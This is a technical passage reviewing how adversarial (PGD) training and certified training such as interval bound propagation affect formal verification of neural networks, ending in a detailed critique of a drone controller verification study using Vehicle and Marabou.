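The straight line x + 0.05 actually ranges from −0.05 to 0.15, so it violates the tolerance of 0.08. If the target is 0.05 throughout the ball, PGD training favours g over the line because g's worst error is half as large. But interval arithmetic computes the same range for both functions, so replacing the line with g makes the network more robust without tightening the provable bound.

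Even a constant function can have a loose bound. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the input z lies between 0 and 1, and two hidden units compute z + 2 and −z + 2. Both units are always active and their sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic bounds it between 3 and 5. If the weights were 100 and −100 instead of 1 and −1, with constants large enough to keep both units active, the output would still be constant, but the computed range would be 200 wide.

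Interval arithmetic multiplies the half-width of the input box by |W|, the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. For two linear layers in a row, the true change in the output depends on |W₂W₁|, in which positive and negative paths can cancel, but the interval bound depends on |W₂||W₁|, which removes the signs before any cancellation can happen. PGD's loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it is the same for two networks that compute the same function, even if one has small weights and the other has large weights that cancel.

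With a single linear layer there is nothing to cancel, and adversarial training shrinks the interval bound because both depend on ε‖w‖₁. Xiao and colleagues infer from this that adversarial training favours sparse weights, meaning that many are zero or nearly zero. They observed the same tendency in deeper networks, but it was too weak to make exact verification efficient.

### Splitting on the units that can switch

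A ReLU unit is unstable on a given ball if some inputs in the ball turn it on and others turn it off. Both units of g are unstable. A complete verifier can repair the failed interval proof by considering each on-off combination separately:

| x | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to −0.05 | Off | Off | 0 |
| −0.05 to 0.05 | On | Off | x + 0.05, so 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | On | On | 0.1 |

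The remaining combination would need x to be both below −0.05 and above 0.05, so the verifier discards it. When both units are on, the verifier also has to subtract their formulas, which gives (x + 0.05) − (x − 0.05) = 0.1. Plain intervals would give 0.05 to 0.15 there and again fail to meet the tolerance. Halving the range of x where both units are on would also work, because plain intervals then give 0.075 to 0.125 on each half.

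Only unstable units add cases, and each one can double the total. Xiao and colleagues therefore expect a network with 1,000 units, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 units, all unstable.

PGD training may create unstable units. The function g is more robust than the straight line because its units switch inside the ball and cap the output. A network that learns to level off in this way around each training point would become more robust but also have more unstable units. This is a conjecture, but Xiao and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable units than they had allowed.

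### Classifiers that survived attacks but resisted proof

Xiao and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with PGD at ε = 0.1 and then added one measure after another:

- ℓ₁ regularisation adds the sizes of all the weights to the loss, which pushes many of them towards zero.
- Small-weight pruning sets weights below 0.001 to zero.
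- ReLU pruning replaces units that nearly always stay on, or nearly always stay off, across the training images.
- The ReLU-stability loss penalises unstable units directly. For each unit it adds −tanh(1 + u·l), where l and u are bounds on the unit's input. The penalty is low if the bounds have the same sign and high if they have opposite signs.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Survive PGD | Proved | Unstable units | Solving time per image |
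|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ₁ regularisation | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 s |
| + small-weight pruning | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + ReLU-stability loss | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The verifier's time limit was an hour per image for the network trained with PGD alone and two minutes for the others. Verifying the PGD-only network was so slow that Xiao and colleagues stopped after 100 images. The verifier proved the network robust on 19 of them and not robust on four, leaving 77 undecided. The network's true robustness on those 100 images could be anywhere from 19% to 96%.

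Accuracy under attack hardly changed from row to row, while the share of images proved robust rose fivefold. Sparse weights and stable units made the proofs possible, and PGD training had not produced enough of either. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.17% to 98.68%. But every network in this comparison had PGD training, so it cannot show whether PGD alone made proofs easier or harder than ordinary training would have.

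On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 of the pixel range, adding the stability loss raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but lowered the share surviving PGD from 31.28% to 26.78% and clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. The two robustness rates also diverged with network size on MNIST at ε = 0.3. A larger network survived PGD slightly more often than the small one (93.25% against 92.05%), but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.60% of the images it tried, compared with 80.68% for the small one.

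These results date from 2018, and verifiers have improved a lot since. The 19% is for one network and one solver, and a modern verifier would probably prove more.

### Training on the bound itself

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training minimises a lower bound. If the upper bound is small enough, it proves that the network is robust.

The most widely used version is interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal and colleagues describe it for classifiers:

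1. Start with the box of permitted inputs, described by its centre μ and half-width r.
2. At each linear layer, compute the new centre Wμ + b and the new half-width |W|r.
3. At each ReLU, apply the function to the lower and upper ends of the range.
4. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class.
5. Compute the loss from these pessimistic scores, mix it with the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

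For a controller, the last two steps are simpler because the pessimistic error is the distance from the recorded command y to the farther end of the output range.

Computing the intervals takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for PGD. They had to raise ε gradually from zero because an untrained network's intervals are very loose, but training tightened them. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, interval arithmetic alone gave an error bound of 8.21% for the trained network, and an exact solver that needed far more computation lowered this only to 8.05%.

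IBP changes the network until a crude method can bound it, which can reduce accuracy. For example, interval arithmetic cannot prove a tolerance of 0.08 for the function g, but it can for 0.8 · g(x) + 0.01, whose computed range is −0.03 to 0.13. This new controller still outputs 0.05 at the centre, but its response to every change in x is 20% weaker. The original already met the tolerance, so weakening the response only makes the tolerance provable with interval arithmetic.

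The loss was severe on a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues report the following error rates at ε = 1/255:

| Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proved upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | None |
| PGD | 51.52% | 70.03% | None |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The IBP network has a guarantee for only about 6% of the images. The PGD network withstood a strong attack on 30% of them but has no guarantee. The PGD network is therefore the better choice for a working classifier, unless the user needs a proof, which only the IBP network provides. Controllers may lose less accuracy under certified training, since the fuel estimator lost much less than the image classifier did. Set-based reinforcement learning applies the same idea to control policies.

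### Combining attacks with bounds

Recent methods use PGD inside certified training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging input, then computes interval bounds over a small box around it instead of over the whole perturbation ball. Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training.

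Melis and colleagues add a teacher, a network they first train with PGD alone. They then train a second network, the student, to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, while an IBP term keeps the student's interval bounds tight. Both networks have the same seven-layer architecture, and both were checked with α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

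| Images and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Survive attacks | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | About 0 |
| | Student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0 |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0 |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0 |
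| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

"About 0" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images. Ten is a small sample, and a verifier that could prove 20% of all images for a network would still prove none of the ten about one time in nine. But it proved none for any teacher, including one trained for MNIST at ε = 0.3, so the rates are very probably low. So even a leading verifier of 2026 has difficulty with PGD-trained classifiers of this size. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) draws the same conclusion about adversarially trained networks, and adds that the best certified networks still have a worse balance of robustness and accuracy than networks tested only by attack.

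When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the IBP term in the student's loss on TinyImageNet, its clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. The share of inputs proved robust also rose at first, but then collapsed. Some training against attacks therefore helps produce provable networks, as long as the loss also includes the IBP bounds.

Progress has been slow at larger radii. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave four certified training methods the same tuning budget and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between clean accuracy and proofs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four performed about equally, and plain IBP was among the best when clean accuracy mattered more. Similarly, in the figures that Melis and colleagues collected, a retuned IBP network can be proved robust on 35.28% of the images, half a point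 less than their student, though with lower clean accuracy. SortNet, an architecture whose output by design never changes by more than its input, reaches 40.39%.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images gave worse results in every comparison the team ran, so many published rates are probably somewhat too high. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 did not change the team's trade-off curves on CIFAR-10, so certified training evidently leaves few images that the verifier needs a long search to decide.

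*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) compared ordinary, PGD and IBP training and reports the opposite ranking. IBP did well on MNIST, with 78% of images certified, but achieved almost nothing on CIFAR-10, where the PGD network reached 94% at small perturbations. The PGD result is plausible if the radius was very small, because few units can then switch and almost any network becomes easy to verify. The 94% is very unlikely to be a share of all test images at the usual radii, because it is higher than the clean accuracy of the PGD teachers that Melis and colleagues trained. The IBP result looks more like a problem with training than a limit of the method, since Gowal and colleagues had already certified about 50% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 with IBP in 2018. The study does support the narrower claim that PGD training can be enough when the perturbation radius is small.

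### How PGD training shifts each input's critical ε

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used binary search to estimate each image's critical ε, the largest radius at which a verifier can prove that the classification stays correct. They allowed up to an hour for each query. The critical ε shows how far each image is from failing, which a success rate at one fixed radius does not. The success rate at any radius is the share of images whose critical ε is at least that large.

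Their study compares PGD training with ordinary training, which Xiao and colleagues did not do. The table gives results for four MNIST architectures. The "gap" is the average distance from the proved critical ε to the smallest radius at which the verifier found a failure.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean proved critical ε | Gap | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 units | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.031 | 0.002 | 3 |
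| | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 | 0.003 | 178 |
| Fully connected, about 3,000 units | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 | 0.003 | 40 |
| | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 | 0.003 | 227 |
| Small convolutional | Ordinary | 98.3% | 0.138 | 0.012 | 484 |
| | PGD | 99.0% | 0.159 | 0.037 | 1,884 |
| | DiffAI | 97.7% | 0.149 | 0.006 | 156 |
| Medium convolutional | Ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127 | 0.016 | 656 |
| | PGD at 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 | 0.053 | 2,004 |
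| | PGD at 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 | 0.036 | 1,537 |

PGD training multiplied the average provable radius by about nine for one fully connected network and four for the other. This is good evidence that it can raise the share proved without help from a relaxation. The averages cover only correctly classified images, and the larger network lost 16 points of accuracy. This does not explain the gain, because that network's mean still rises from 0.068 to 0.223 when misclassified images count as zero. A more serious problem is that the ordinary networks came from earlier studies, while Bosman and colleagues trained and tuned the PGD versions themselves, so the attack was not the only thing that changed.

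Timeouts also rose in every PGD-trained network, which made the result for the medium convolutional network unclear. PGD training at 0.1 raised its proved mean only from 0.127 to 0.133, but the true mean lies between 0.133 and 0.186 for the PGD network and between 0.127 and 0.143 for the ordinary one. The network may therefore have become a good deal more robust in ways that the verifier could not prove.

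DiffAI, a form of certified training, shortened verification, while PGD training lengthened it. On the small convolutional network, the full set of verification runs took 537 hours after ordinary training, 1,957 after PGD and 160 after DiffAI. The proved radius was slightly smaller with DiffAI than with PGD.

The method failed on harder images. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier resolved no queries for 30% of the images after ordinary training and 62% after PGD training, so Bosman and colleagues excluded CIFAR-10 from their conclusions.

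### What carries over to small controllers

Most of the failures above come from the verifier's limits, and a small controller is much easier to verify. The drone's network has at most 2,048 on-off patterns, while the unstable units in Xiao and colleagues' first classifier could have up to 2¹⁵¹⁸. If a complete verifier settles nearly every query, the share proved robust is close to the share that is truly robust, so large cancelling weights and loose intervals matter little. PGD training then only has to make the controller actually more robust, and it is better suited to this when the output is a number than when it is a class label. The fully connected networks in Bosman and colleagues' study fit this expectation, though they are much larger than the drone's. It remains an expectation, however, and some queries in the drone study timed out even with eleven hidden units.

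Having few inputs also makes proofs easier. A verifier can halve the range of each of the drone's six inputs and check 64 smaller boxes, which roughly halves the error of interval arithmetic. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the same step would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Qin and colleagues tested a system with only three state variables. They trained a network to predict the motion of a damped pendulum and checked that the predicted energy never rose. The network models the plant rather than controlling it, but it has about as many inputs and outputs as a controller. They compared their relaxation with a search over a grid of 239,000 points. For balls of radius 0.02 around the test states, the grid search found that the property held for 73.98% of states, and the relaxation proved it for 70.00%. At radius 0.06, the difference was 22.05 percentage points. A grid can miss violations between its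 points, but a difference this large suggests that relaxation error matters even in three dimensions once the ball is big enough. The training method also affected the proved rate, even without attacks. At radius 0.06, the rate was 64.16% for a network trained with an added penalty for violating energy conservation, and 34.53% for one trained only to predict accurately.

Even when a controller is small enough to verify exactly, a closed-loop proof still has relaxation error, because the reachability tool over-estimates the set of states at every control step. If each of the fifty steps in the car-braking benchmark made the set 10% too wide, and the car's dynamics did not shrink it, the last set would be 117 times too wide. A small controller is therefore still easier to verify in closed loop if it is easy to bound tightly.

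## A drone controller tested across perturbation sizes

In the glider study, Kessler and colleagues tested directly whether PGD training makes a small controller easier to verify. They expected a generally more robust network to do better under verification. They trained two networks on the same recorded PID commands, with the same structure (hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 ReLU units) and the same number of passes through the data. One network had standard training and the other had PGD training with the added slope penalty. They then checked both networks around every training point, for four perturbation radii and four tolerance settings. They also tested general flight rules and whole flights.

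They found a "marginal improvement" in local robustness and judged the approach moderately successful, which may be too generous. At a given tolerance, the success rates change little when the radius grows tenfold, which suggests that the rates depend largely on how closely each network fits the recorded commands.

### How each point got its verdict

Kessler and colleagues wrote the property in Vehicle, a language for stating what a neural network should do. Vehicle takes the rule, the network, the data and values such as ε, and translates them into queries for a verifier, in this case Marabou. The rule for a training point x\* is

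for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε: |f(x) − f(x\*)| ≤ L\*/ε

where L\* is a constant that they varied. Despite its name, L\* is not a limit on the network's slope, because the rule divides it by ε.

The rule compares two outputs of the same network, but Marabou accepts only one copy of a network per query. The researchers therefore built a doubled network with two outputs and twelve inputs, the first six for the recorded state and the last six for the perturbed one. They also required the perturbed state to stay within the range of the training data, which excludes part of the perturbation ball when the recorded state is near the edge of that range.

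Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial chapter on image classifiers, contains very similar code. Its rule for a whole dataset returns a separate result for each image, since a single result for the whole set would almost always be negative. In one exercise, readers run the check on, for example, 500 images and record how the success rate falls as ε grows. The drone study does the same for a controller and also varies the tolerance.

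Marabou tries to find a counterexample for each point. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe the search, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Compute the range of every unit for inputs in the ball. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout becomes a linear function.
2. Replace the remaining ReLU units with a relaxation, and look for a solution that violates the property while breaking the true ReLU rules as little as possible.
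3. If the solution breaks no ReLU rule, it is a real counterexample.
4. If even the relaxed problem has no solution, this case contains no counterexample.
5. Otherwise, pick the unit that contributes most to the remaining errors, split the problem into "on" and "off" cases, and repeat.

This procedure is complete for ReLU networks. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition and scored highest among the verifiers that did not use a GPU.

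### The success rates

The table gives the share of training points at which Marabou proved the property. Where the two networks differ, the standard network's result comes first and the PGD-trained network's second. "Timeout" means Marabou ran out of time before verifying 100 points.

| ε | L\* = 0.00001 | L\* = 0.0001 | L\* = 0.001 | L\* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Both 100% | Both 100% | Both 100% | Both 100% |
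| 0.0001 | 96.1% / 99.7% | Both 100% | Both 100% | Both 100% |
| 0.001 | 17.0% / 23.9% | 98.5% / 99.7% | Both 100% | Both 100% |
| 0.01 | Timeout / 0% | Timeout / 13.6% | Timeout / 92.5% | Both 100% |

Both networks score 100% in ten of the sixteen cells. The PGD-trained network is ahead in three others, by 3.6, 6.9 and 1.2 percentage points, and is the only one with a result in the remaining three.

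The two small gains look larger when measured by the share of points without a proof, which falls from 3.9% to 0.3% at ε = 0.0001 and L\* = 0.00001, and from 1.5% to 0.3% at ε = 0.001 and L\* = 0.0001. In the third cell, PGD training raises the share of points with a proof from 17.0% to 23.9%, so most points still have no proof.

Kessler and colleagues don't say how many points these percentages are based on. Nine flights with 24 commands each would make 216 points, but one failure among 216 gives 99.5%, so a rate of 99.7% needs a larger set. If every cell covers the same points, the smallest set that reproduces all the percentages has 389. The three gains would then be 14, 27 and 5 additional points.

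The radii are small in physical terms. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, a companion paper on the same drone, give the positions in metres. That makes it possible to convert ε into sensor errors:

| ε | Error in pitch | Error in horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0005° | 0.4 mm |
| 0.0001 | 0.005° | 4 mm |
| 0.001 | 0.05° | 4 cm |
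| 0.01 | 0.5° | 41 cm |

A small satellite-navigation receiver is often off by a metre or more, so only the largest radius is close to a realistic error for a drone outdoors. At that radius, the standard network has a result in just one cell, where both networks score 100%. All three measured gains are for position errors of 4 cm or less.

### A tolerance that shrinks as the ball grows

Casadio and colleagues showed that a network with Lipschitz constant L meets standard robustness with a tolerance of L × ε. The drone study's rule divides by ε instead, so at a fixed L\*, each tenfold increase in ε also makes the tolerance ten times smaller. The standard network's fall from 96.1% to 17.0% in the first column therefore does not isolate the effect of perturbation size on robustness.

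The program probably did divide L\* by ε, as printed. If it had multiplied them, the strictest tolerance in the table would have been 0.0000000001, in the top left cell. Both networks score 100% in that cell, which would be almost impossible for a working controller at that tolerance.

Kessler and colleagues correctly point out that any counterexample to their rule also violates Lipschitz robustness with L = L\*. But passing the rule is very weak evidence of Lipschitz robustness. At ε = 0.001 and L\* = 0.0001, the Lipschitz condition allows the output to change by at most 0.0000001 within the ball, while their rule allows a change of 0.1, a million times as much.

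Grouping the cells by tolerance makes the results easier to interpret. The third column gives the tolerance divided by ε. If the rule works as written, a point can fail only when the output changes faster than this ratio, on average, between the recorded state and some other state in the ball.

| Tolerance L\*/ε | ε | Slope needed to fail | Standard | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | All four (ten cells) | Over 100 | 100% | 100% |
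| 0.1 | 0.0001 | Over 1,000 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | Over 100 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Over 10 | Timeout | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | Over 10 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Over 1 | Timeout | 13.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Over 0.1 | Timeout | 0% |

These tolerances almost certainly refer to commands scaled to run from 0 to 1. The drone's raw commands span only 0.012, from 0.181 to 0.193, so a tolerance of 0.1 in raw units would be about eight times the whole range. Hardly any controller could fail at that tolerance, yet some points did fail. If the commands are scaled, a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a change of 0.0012 in raw units.

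This explains the ceiling at 100%. A tolerance of 1 allows the command to change by its entire range, so a controller could switch from its strongest pitch-up to its strongest pitch-down command within the ball and still pass. We therefore learn almost nothing about either network from the ten cells with a tolerance of 1 or more, and can distinguish a robust controller from a fragile one only with the other six.

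A good controller should not meet the strictest requirements everywhere. If a controller uses its whole command range as one of its inputs crosses its own full range, its average slope is 1, so an input change of 0.01 changes the command by 0.01 on average. The strictest cell allows a change of only 0.001. A network that passed at every training point would barely respond to the drone's state, at least near the states where the teacher flew. The PGD-trained network's score of 0% in that cell therefore does not indicate a defect.

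### Why a timeout is not a failure

Kessler and colleagues rightly left the cells for the three timeouts blank. Scoring them as zero would have produced gains of up to 92.5 percentage points for PGD training. The yearly verification competition also treats undecided results differently from wrong ones. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a tool in the 2025 competition earned ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout or an unknown result, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

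The completed cells still limit what the missing results could be. A point that is robust on a large ball is also robust on any smaller ball around it at the same tolerance. If the points without a proof in the completed cells really violate the property, the standard network's true rates at ε = 0.01 must lie in these ranges:

| Tolerance at ε = 0.01 | Standard: possible range | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
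| 0.1 | 0% to 96.1% | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0% to 17.0% | 13.6% |
| 0.001 | 0% to 17.0% | 0% |

The standard network could have been slightly ahead in all of these cells, or far behind in the first. The study cannot show which network is more robust at the largest radius.

The timeouts probably reflect a problem with Marabou, because the drone's network is so small. For each training point, a simple program could go through all 2,048 on-off patterns and solve a linear problem with six variables for each. The doubled network has 22 units, but the eleven in the first copy receive a fixed input, so they cannot switch and add no cases. The timeouts might still be evidence that PGD training makes verification faster, since Marabou finished on one network and not on the other, although Bosman and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers.

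The standard network should have been easy to decide in the strict cells. At ε = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01, 83% of its points had no proof. Any counterexample Marabou found there is also a counterexample for a larger ball around the same point at the same or a stricter tolerance, so it could have been reused without a new search.

The doubling may have slowed Marabou down. In one of its parallel modes, Marabou by default divides a query by splitting the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and by splitting on the ReLU units if it has more. The workaround raised the number of inputs to the drone's network from six to twelve, so if the researchers used this mode with its default settings, Marabou would have split on the ReLU units. They count the timeouts among the limitations of the tools they used.

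### A higher rate on a larger ball

At a tolerance of 0.1, the standard network passes at 96.1% of points for ε = 0.0001 and at 98.5% for ε = 0.001. Exact checking of the rule on the same points cannot produce this result, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so every point that passes on the larger ball must also pass on the smaller one. With 389 points, at least nine would have to pass on the larger ball and fail on the smaller one.

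The discrepancy may arise because the two cells cover different sets of points. A cell could also include a few timeouts that the researchers counted as failures, since they left a cell blank only if Marabou had verified fewer than 100 points. Rounding is a third possibility, because the values are very small. The discrepancy is 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.2-point gain from PGD training at ε = 0.001 and two thirds of the 3.6-point gain at ε = 0.0001. Neither gain is reliable until someone explains the discrepancy. It matters less for the 6.9-point gain at the stricter tolerance.

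### Robustness or a closer fit

A larger problem lies in the published code. The written rule compares the network's output at x with its output at x\*. In the listing, however, the reference value comes from a dataset called "trainingOutputs". If that dataset contains the teacher's recorded commands, the program tested

y − f(x) ≤ L\*/ε

where y is the recorded command. The left side is the sum of two parts:

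y − f(x) = [y − f(x\*)] + [f(x\*) − f(x)]

The first part is the network's error at the recorded state, which is unrelated to robustness. The second is the change in its output within the ball. Suppose the recorded command is 0.60 and the network outputs 0.45 everywhere in the ball. The network is perfectly robust there, but it fails at a tolerance of 0.1 because its command is 0.15 too low.

The listing also checks only one direction. If the network outputs 0.60 at the recorded state but 0.95 elsewhere in the ball, it passes at any tolerance, because y − f(x) is negative. A complete check would need a second condition for outputs that are too high.

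The template may explain the choice of reference. Vehicle's tutorial code takes the correct labels from the dataset, which is appropriate for checking that an image keeps its correct class. Casadio and colleagues warned against doing this for standard robustness, because the result then mixes accuracy with robustness.

The published rates fit this explanation well. For the PGD-trained network, 76.1% of points have no proof at ε = 0.001 with a tolerance of 0.01. If the program had used the network's own output as the reference, the command at each violating point would have to change by more than 0.01 within a distance of 0.001. If it kept changing that fast, it would change by more than 0.1 within a distance of 0.01. But only 7.5% of points fail at ε = 0.01 with a tolerance of 0.1. So at more than two thirds of the points, the output would have to change steeply next to the recorded state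 and level off just beyond it. A network with eleven ReLU units is very unlikely to do that around hundreds of different states.

Errors of fit explain the same figures easily. A network whose command is typically off by a few percent of the range will often miss a tolerance of 1% and rarely miss one of 10%, however small the ball. As a rough check, suppose that each network's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and choose its width to match the success rate at a tolerance of 0.01 and ε = 0.001. The width then predicts the rate at a tolerance of 0.1:

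| | Standard | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed standard deviation, as a share of the command range | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Errors below 0.01: predicted | 17% | 24% |
| Success rate at tolerance 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| Errors below 0.1: predicted | 97% | 99.8% |
| Success rates at tolerance 0.1, for the two smaller radii | 96.1% and 98.5% | 99.7% and 99.7% |

The assumed errors are also realistic in size. Flinkow and colleagues trained a larger network for the same drone without a robustness term, and its root-mean-square error was 0.00036, or 3.0% of the command range.

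If this explanation is right, the success rates at the smaller radii mostly measure accuracy on the training data, and the PGD-trained network scored higher because it fitted that data better. This conclusion is inferred from the figures and listing in Kessler and colleagues' paper, though they do not draw it themselves, and three things count against it.

First, the researchers may have filled the dataset with the network's own outputs. They evidently meant to compare two outputs of the network, because they would not have needed a doubled network to compare against recorded commands. Second, a one-sided test should pass at least half the points if the errors fall evenly on both sides of zero and the ball is small, but the measured rates were only 17.0% and 23.9%. Either the program that produced the rates also checked the other direction, or both networks' commands tended to be too low.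 Third, the slope penalty should make a network fit its data less closely, not more. But two training runs of a network this small can produce quite different errors, so the difference in fit could be chance.

The researchers may also have run code that differs from the listing. Rerunning the code with the network's own output as the reference would resolve the uncertainty. The correction would be small because the doubled network already computes that output.

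The test is still useful if the reference is the teacher's command. When ε rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the PGD-trained network's rate drops from 99.7% to 92.5% at a tolerance of 0.1 and from 23.9% to 13.6% at a tolerance of 0.01, so changes within the ball evidently begin to matter at the larger radius. If the program checked both directions, then in 92.5% of cases the command provably stays within a tenth of the command range of the teacher's command, for pitch errors of up to half a degree and position errors of up to 41 cm. That is arguably more useful to an engineer than a guarantee that the command stays close to the network's own output, which could be wrong. But these results don't show whether PGD training helps, because there is no result for the standard network to compare them with.

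### One network per method, with unequal accuracy

Even if the code is correct, the comparison uses only one network per training method. Training starts from random weights, and a network with one unit in its last hidden layer is especially sensitive to them because its whole output depends on that unit. A second pair of networks could easily show a larger gain, no gain or a loss. Checking more points would not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from the training runs. Training ten networks per method would give some idea of how much the rates vary by chance, and networks of this size take little computation to train.

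All the tested points also come from the training data, so the rates show the networks at their best. The drone will reach other states in flight, particularly if its controller steers differently from the PID teacher, and the local tests do not cover those states.

The most important missing figure is each network's accuracy. Kessler and colleagues assumed both networks could control the drone reasonably well, but acknowledge that this may not always have been true. They suggest comparing networks with the same R² on separate test data. R² is the share of the variation in the commands that a network reproduces, so a network that always gives the average command scores zero.

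Accuracy matters whichever reference the program used. If it compared outputs with the network's own output, a less accurate but flatter controller would score higher. If it compared them with the recorded commands, a more accurate controller would score higher without being more robust.

Flinkow and colleagues show how much accuracy can drop on this drone. They trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units to satisfy a Lipschitz condition with L = 0.3, using PGD with 50 steps and 80 restarts to find violations. For the loss, they used a "differentiable logic", which turns a rule into a penalty that training can reduce, and tried two versions, DL2 and fuzzy logic.

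| Training | Error (RMSE) | Error as a share of the command range | Test states that survive the PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00036 | 3% | 0% |
| PGD with DL2 | 0.00185 | 15% | 71.88% |
| PGD with fuzzy logic | 0.00217 | 18% | 93.75% |

Training for the Lipschitz condition made the error five to six times larger, and the version that resisted attacks best was also the least accurate. The condition is demanding because a controller with a slope of at most 0.3 cannot use its full command range in response to any one input. It also applies to a much larger region than an ε-ball, since it limits only the vertical position to a band around the target line and lets the other five inputs vary over their full ranges. A milder condition would probably increase the error less.

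Flinkow and colleagues used a different network and loss, and tested robustness only with attacks, not with a verifier. Still, their results give reason to doubt that the two networks in the verification study were equally accurate. A difference in accuracy much smaller than those in this table could produce a gain of a few percentage points in the success rate.

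## Whether the drone's gains extend to general rules and to flight

Kessler and colleagues ultimately wanted to guarantee that, from any starting state, the drone would eventually come within a small distance y\* of its line and stay there for good. Neither of their tools could check this, because Marabou does not accept the drone's differential equations and CORA covers only a limited time. They therefore used Marabou to test general rules about the network's commands and CORA to test whole flights. They tested the same standard and PGD-trained networks as in the local robustness tests.

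### Four rules and their critical distances

Local robustness concerns small changes around a recorded state. A general rule, such as "if the drone is far above the line, pitch down", applies to every state in a large region, including states that no flight passed through. In the drone study, that region can include any combination of the six inputs within the ranges of the training data. Even at the largest radius, 0.01, the balls around 400 training points fill about one forty-millionth of that space, so a network could pass every local test and still break a general rule almost everywhere else.

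Three of the four rules refer to a command of 0.187, which separates pitching up from pitching down. For each network and rule, the researchers looked for the critical distance, the value of y\* at which Marabou proves the rule.

| Rule | Standard | PGD | DL2 | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least y\* above the line: pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 2. At least y\* below the line: pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
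| 3. Within y\* of the line, pitch angle near −44°: moderate command | Failed | Failed | No figure | No figure |
| 4. Up to y\* above the line, rotating downwards quickly and moving fast: pitch up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are for networks trained on the rules themselves, one network per rule. For rules 1 and 2, a shorter distance is better. Kessler and colleagues report that rule 3 failed and rule 4 passed at every distance for all the networks they tested.

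They see the result for rule 1 as a clear improvement, but call the distances for rules 1 and 2 so large "as to be useless in real applications". The drone is 7 cm long, and a guarantee that begins 30 metres from the line does not cover ordinary steering errors.

Some of the passes may hold only because the rule applies to no states. For the same drone, Flinkow and colleagues list input ranges of 0.48 to 41.71 metres for horizontal position and −41.68 to 4.20 metres for height. Within these ranges, no state is more than 45.9 metres above the line or 41.2 metres below it. If the verification study used the same ranges, rule 1 at a distance of 46 metres and rule 2 at 42 metres apply to no states, so any network would pass. In that case, the standard network has no meaningful guarantee under either rule, and no training method achieved one for rule 2.

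The PGD-trained network's 30 metres covers states in about 7% of the range of positions. To reach them, the drone would have to be at least 26 metres forward and no lower than −12 metres. The teacher follows the line down, so its flights probably never came close to these states. PGD training did not search there either, unless its radius was very large. The improvement therefore comes from how the network extrapolates. A network with gentle slopes may be less likely to reverse its command far from the data, but with only one network per method, the difference could also be chance.

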